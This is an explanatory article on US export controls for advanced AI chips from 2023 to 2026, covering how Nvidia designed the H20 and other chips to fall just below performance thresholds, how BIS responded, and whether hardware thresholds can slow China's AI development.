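Two larger changes to US chip policy left the notification scheme in place. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 but never enforced, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2026) changed how BIS reviews licence applications for certain chips, but did not amend part 740 of the regulations, which contains NAC. In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed NAC and ACA among the exceptions available for 3A090 chips.

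BIS amended part 740 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), restores the earlier licence requirements for China and the other listed countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has a US parent company, so the last row of the table no longer applies to those five countries.

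BIS did not mention NAC in its summary of the November changes. The amendments to part 740 may only remove license exceptions that the AI Diffusion Rule had added. NAC therefore appears to have remained available for gray-zone chips in late 2026.

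## Reactions in 2023 and the chips later built to fit the limits

The chip industry's first objections to the October 2023 rule were mainly about lost sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, warned that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm the US industry without making the country safer, because foreign customers would look for other suppliers. It asked the administration to coordinate with allies so that companies in those countries faced the same limits.

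Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Export Compliance Daily that US firms would lose the most profitable part of their market, and with it money they would have spent on developing the next generation of chips. He said Chinese companies would also have one more reason to develop their own chips.

The day before the release, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had tried to answer the criticism that the rule was too broad. "We don't want to be more restrictive than necessary," she told reporters on a call, and the rule exempted most chips for games, phones, laptops and electric cars. Neither addressed the complaint that the United States was acting alone, and an official on the same call declined to say whether allies would adopt matching controls.

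Analysts at CNAS were more favourable. Paul Scharre saw evidence that the administration would adapt to whatever companies and China did next. Elizabeth Rosenberg thought BIS now understood legal circumvention better, but pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips through cloud computing services. She also accepted that the controls made it harder for US chip companies to compete abroad. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican who had often criticised BIS for weak enforcement, welcomed the rule and called for "continued vigilance" against workarounds.

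Others expected few workarounds. Rhodium Group read the rule as a signal not to design chips for China, and believed it had ended AMD's plans for Chinese versions of two datacenter chips. Patel and colleagues wrote on 24 October that Nvidia had "no way to really game these rules", even with a completely new design. They also predicted that no chip within the limits could run large language models efficiently.

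### What the rule cost Nvidia

On 17 October, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, and any system containing them. The company warned that it might have to delay new products and move some operations out of the affected countries. It still expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results, because demand elsewhere was strong.

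Nvidia then lost the 30 days it had expected before the rule took effect. On 23 October the government told the company that the controls applied immediately to its datacenter chips with a TPP of 4800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). That covered the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S, but not the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had been trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. The Journal estimated that the rule could cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders.

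In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that about 20 to 25 per cent of datacenter revenue had come from sales to China and the other affected countries of products that now needed a licence, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. By February 2024, China's share had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage", Fortune (2024) reported. Nvidia had received no licences to ship restricted products there.

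Even so, Nvidia's net profit for the year to 28 January 2024 rose by 581 per cent to $29.8 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could make, so Atkinson's warning about research money did not come true for the company that year. A company with fewer other customers could have suffered much more.

More evidence supported his warning about Chinese substitutes. By November 2023, several large Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei's Ascend 910B, whose performance fell between the A100's and the H100's. Huawei must have designed the chip before the October rule, so the rule did not prompt its development, but the rule did remove the A800 and H800 as competitors.

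### The H20, L20 and L2

Sixteen days after writing that Nvidia could not design around the rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that it had done so with three new datacenter products for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Nvidia already had samples and planned to begin mass production within a month.

The table uses specifications from Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*.

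| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit it narrowly avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2400 (1.3 per cent below) |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 (about 2 per cent below) |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1600 (3.5 per cent below) |

If any of the three had been slightly faster, it would have fallen into the gray zone.

Nvidia stayed below the limits by reusing existing dies. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100, with about 85 per cent less computing performance. The L20 uses the die of the RTX 4090 and has a little over a third of that card's TPP. The L2 uses the die of the L4, a card that the density limit had restricted. Its TPP is a fifth lower than the L4's, which puts it below 1600, where the density limit no longer applies.

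Some press reports suggested that Nvidia was evading the law. Patrick Moorhead, head of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, called this "laughable" because the new products complied with the published limits and Nvidia had far too much to lose by breaking them. He was right that the products were legal, but BIS also wanted to keep China from getting chips useful for advanced AI, and the H20 turned out to be very useful for that purpose.

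### Why the H20 could outperform the H100

The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's peak computing performance, yet Patel, Nishball and Xie found that it was more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference (running a trained model). The reason is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processing units. If memory is too slow, the processing units sit idle until data arrives, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

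A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each one. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, that is answering a single user:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 3,350 |
| Time to read 70 gigabytes of parameters | 17.5 milliseconds | 20.9 milliseconds |
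| Time to do 140 billion operations at peak speed | 0.47 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |

Reading data from memory takes so much longer than calculating that the H100's extra computing performance makes almost no difference. The H20 produces about 19 per cent more tokens per second than the H100, close to the advantage that the analysts reported.

The H20's lead depends on how many users the chip serves at once. A chip can read the parameters once and use them for a whole batch of requests, so the reading time stays the same as the batch grows, while the calculation time increases. With 100 users, the H20 would need 47 milliseconds of calculation for each round of tokens, while the H100 would still finish in about 21 milliseconds. This estimate leaves out the data that the chip has to read for each user's conversation, and including it would help the H20. In training, a chip processes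 thousands of tokens together, so calculation usually takes longer than reading and the H100 is several times faster.

The October 2023 rule did not limit memory or interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 an NVLink speed of 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the H800's. Nvidia also gave the chip 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the most common H100.

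Nvidia kept designing chips for China after the rule, and Chinese customers bought one of them, the H20, in large numbers. It brought in about $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

### Washington's response to the redesigned chips

In December 2023 Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to fit under a limit and it still let China do advanced AI work, she would restrict that chip the next day. But the government didn't restrict the H20 until April 2025, almost a year and a half after the first samples, when Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president.

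Before that, in December 2024, BIS had restricted exports to China of advanced high-bandwidth memory, but only when it was sold separately. The rule set a limit of 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre on "memory bandwidth density", which is a memory stack's bandwidth divided by its area. CSIS identified Huawei as a main target, because it bought this memory from foreign suppliers for its Ascend chips. Huawei could no longer legally buy HBM3, one generation of this memory, but Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which contained 96 gigabytes of it.

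The government closed that gap on 9 April 2025, when it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China now required a licence. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government's stated reason was the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. AMD's MI308 needed a licence too, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

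BIS had brought back interconnect bandwidth as a test 18 months after dropping it. This time a chip was covered if it matched the H20 on either measure, so slowing only its interconnect would not have exempted it. But the wording gave exporters no numbers apart from the H20's own specifications and did not explain how to combine the two measures.

Nvidia first expected the requirement to cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion of H20s. The company was soon reported to be working on another replacement. TrendForce, a market research firm, described a planned chip with slower NVLink and ordinary graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. With these changes, Nvidia was again cutting the specifications that the government had begun to measure.

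In July 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). In December Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, if the US government received a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra, a publisher of legal analysis. The announcement also covered AMD's MI325X.

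The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips that meet both of these conditions:

- TPP below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

A chip that exceeds either limit still faces a presumption of denial. Both limits are slightly above the MI325X's specifications, a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have chosen them to keep that chip within them, much as it set the 2023 limits just low enough to restrict the A100.

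Under the new policy, exporters may ship China at most half as many units of a product as they ship to US customers, and these exports may not delay American orders. An independent US laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere still face a presumption of denial.

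In a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This resembles the industry's 2023 argument that restrictions push customers towards other suppliers. But Beijing did not immediately cooperate, and White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

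BIS addressed Rosenberg's concern about cloud access in November 2026, three years after she raised it. Morrison Foerster explain that exporters now need a licence if they know that restricted chips will go to a datacenter, in any country, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H100s. The limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked datacenters, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the chips among several buildings.

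### The thresholds in late 2026

The October 2023 thresholds still decide which processors fall under 3A090. BIS changed how it reviews licence applications in January 2026 but did not amend the control list, and Morrison Foerster report no change to the chip thresholds in the November rule. The later measures apply alongside them:

| Measure | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, October 2023 | TPP of 4800 or more, or TPP of 1600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence required |
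| 3A090.b, October 2023 | The next tier of TPP and density | Notice or licence required |
| Memory controls, December 2024 | More than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre | Licence required for memory sold separately |
| H20 requirement, April 2025 | The H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination | Licence required, with no stated end date |
| Review policy, January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Case-by-case review if other conditions are met |
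| Remote access rule, November 2026 | More than 12 million total TPP for Chinese-headquartered companies | Licence required for chips going to the datacenter |

BIS also made it harder to claim that a chip is below the limits. A January 2025 rule requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted datacenter products unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gave factories fewer ways to show this for chips from designers that the US government has not approved.

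### Can hardware thresholds work?

The H20 became the main example in an argument against the whole approach. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The model performed as well as leading open models on several tests, and Tencent stated in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s. The training code was written for servers with eight GPUs each, connected by a fast datacenter network, which is the kind of large cluster that the controls were supposed to prevent.

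Gupta and colleagues credit better software. Like DeepSeek's V3, Hunyuan-Large uses only a few of its experts for each token. Tencent used 16-bit numbers to save memory and time, and DeepSpeed, Microsoft's free software, to divide the model among many chips. The H20's large memory also helped, because it let the model fit on fewer chips, which reduced the traffic between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that Chinese companies can overcome any performance threshold this way, and that manufacturers will keep supplying chips just below it. They doubt that lower thresholds would help, since Chinese companies also stockpile chips, smuggle them, rent them abroad and buy from Huawei.

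Hunyuan-Large shows that a strong model can be trained on H20s, but the paper does not report how many chips Tencent used or how long training took. It also puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, although the H20's peak speed for AI calculations is about 15 per cent of the H100's. At peak speed, a company would need about 13,700 H20s to match the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3, and they would draw about 5.5 megawatts, compared with 1.4 for the H800s. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the H20's fast memory and links should let it work closer to its peak, but the extra cost would still be large.

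Raimondo's stated aim was to "significantly slow" China's development of frontier AI, and higher costs can slow it even if Chinese companies succeed. Better software may not defeat this aim, because American companies can use the same techniques on faster chips. The argument in *Whack-a-Chip* is stronger if the aim is to deny China a particular military capability. As software improves, that capability needs less computing power, and eventually chips below any fixed threshold will be enough.

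The researchers propose instead to identify the most dangerous uses of AI and measure how well models trained on limited hardware perform at them. The results would show the government how far a Chinese developer could get with the chips it can legally buy, and help BIS set better thresholds. Testing alone would not stop anyone from training such a model.

Nvidia found a way around each test, but its replacement chips for China were much weaker from 2023 onwards, which the "whack-a-mole" comparison also leaves out. The H800 kept all of the H100's performance at the precisions used for AI training, while the H20 lost about 85 per cent of it. The next design was reportedly going to lose high-bandwidth memory as well. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, and Nvidia did not have to redesign it for China, because the US government changed its licensing policy.
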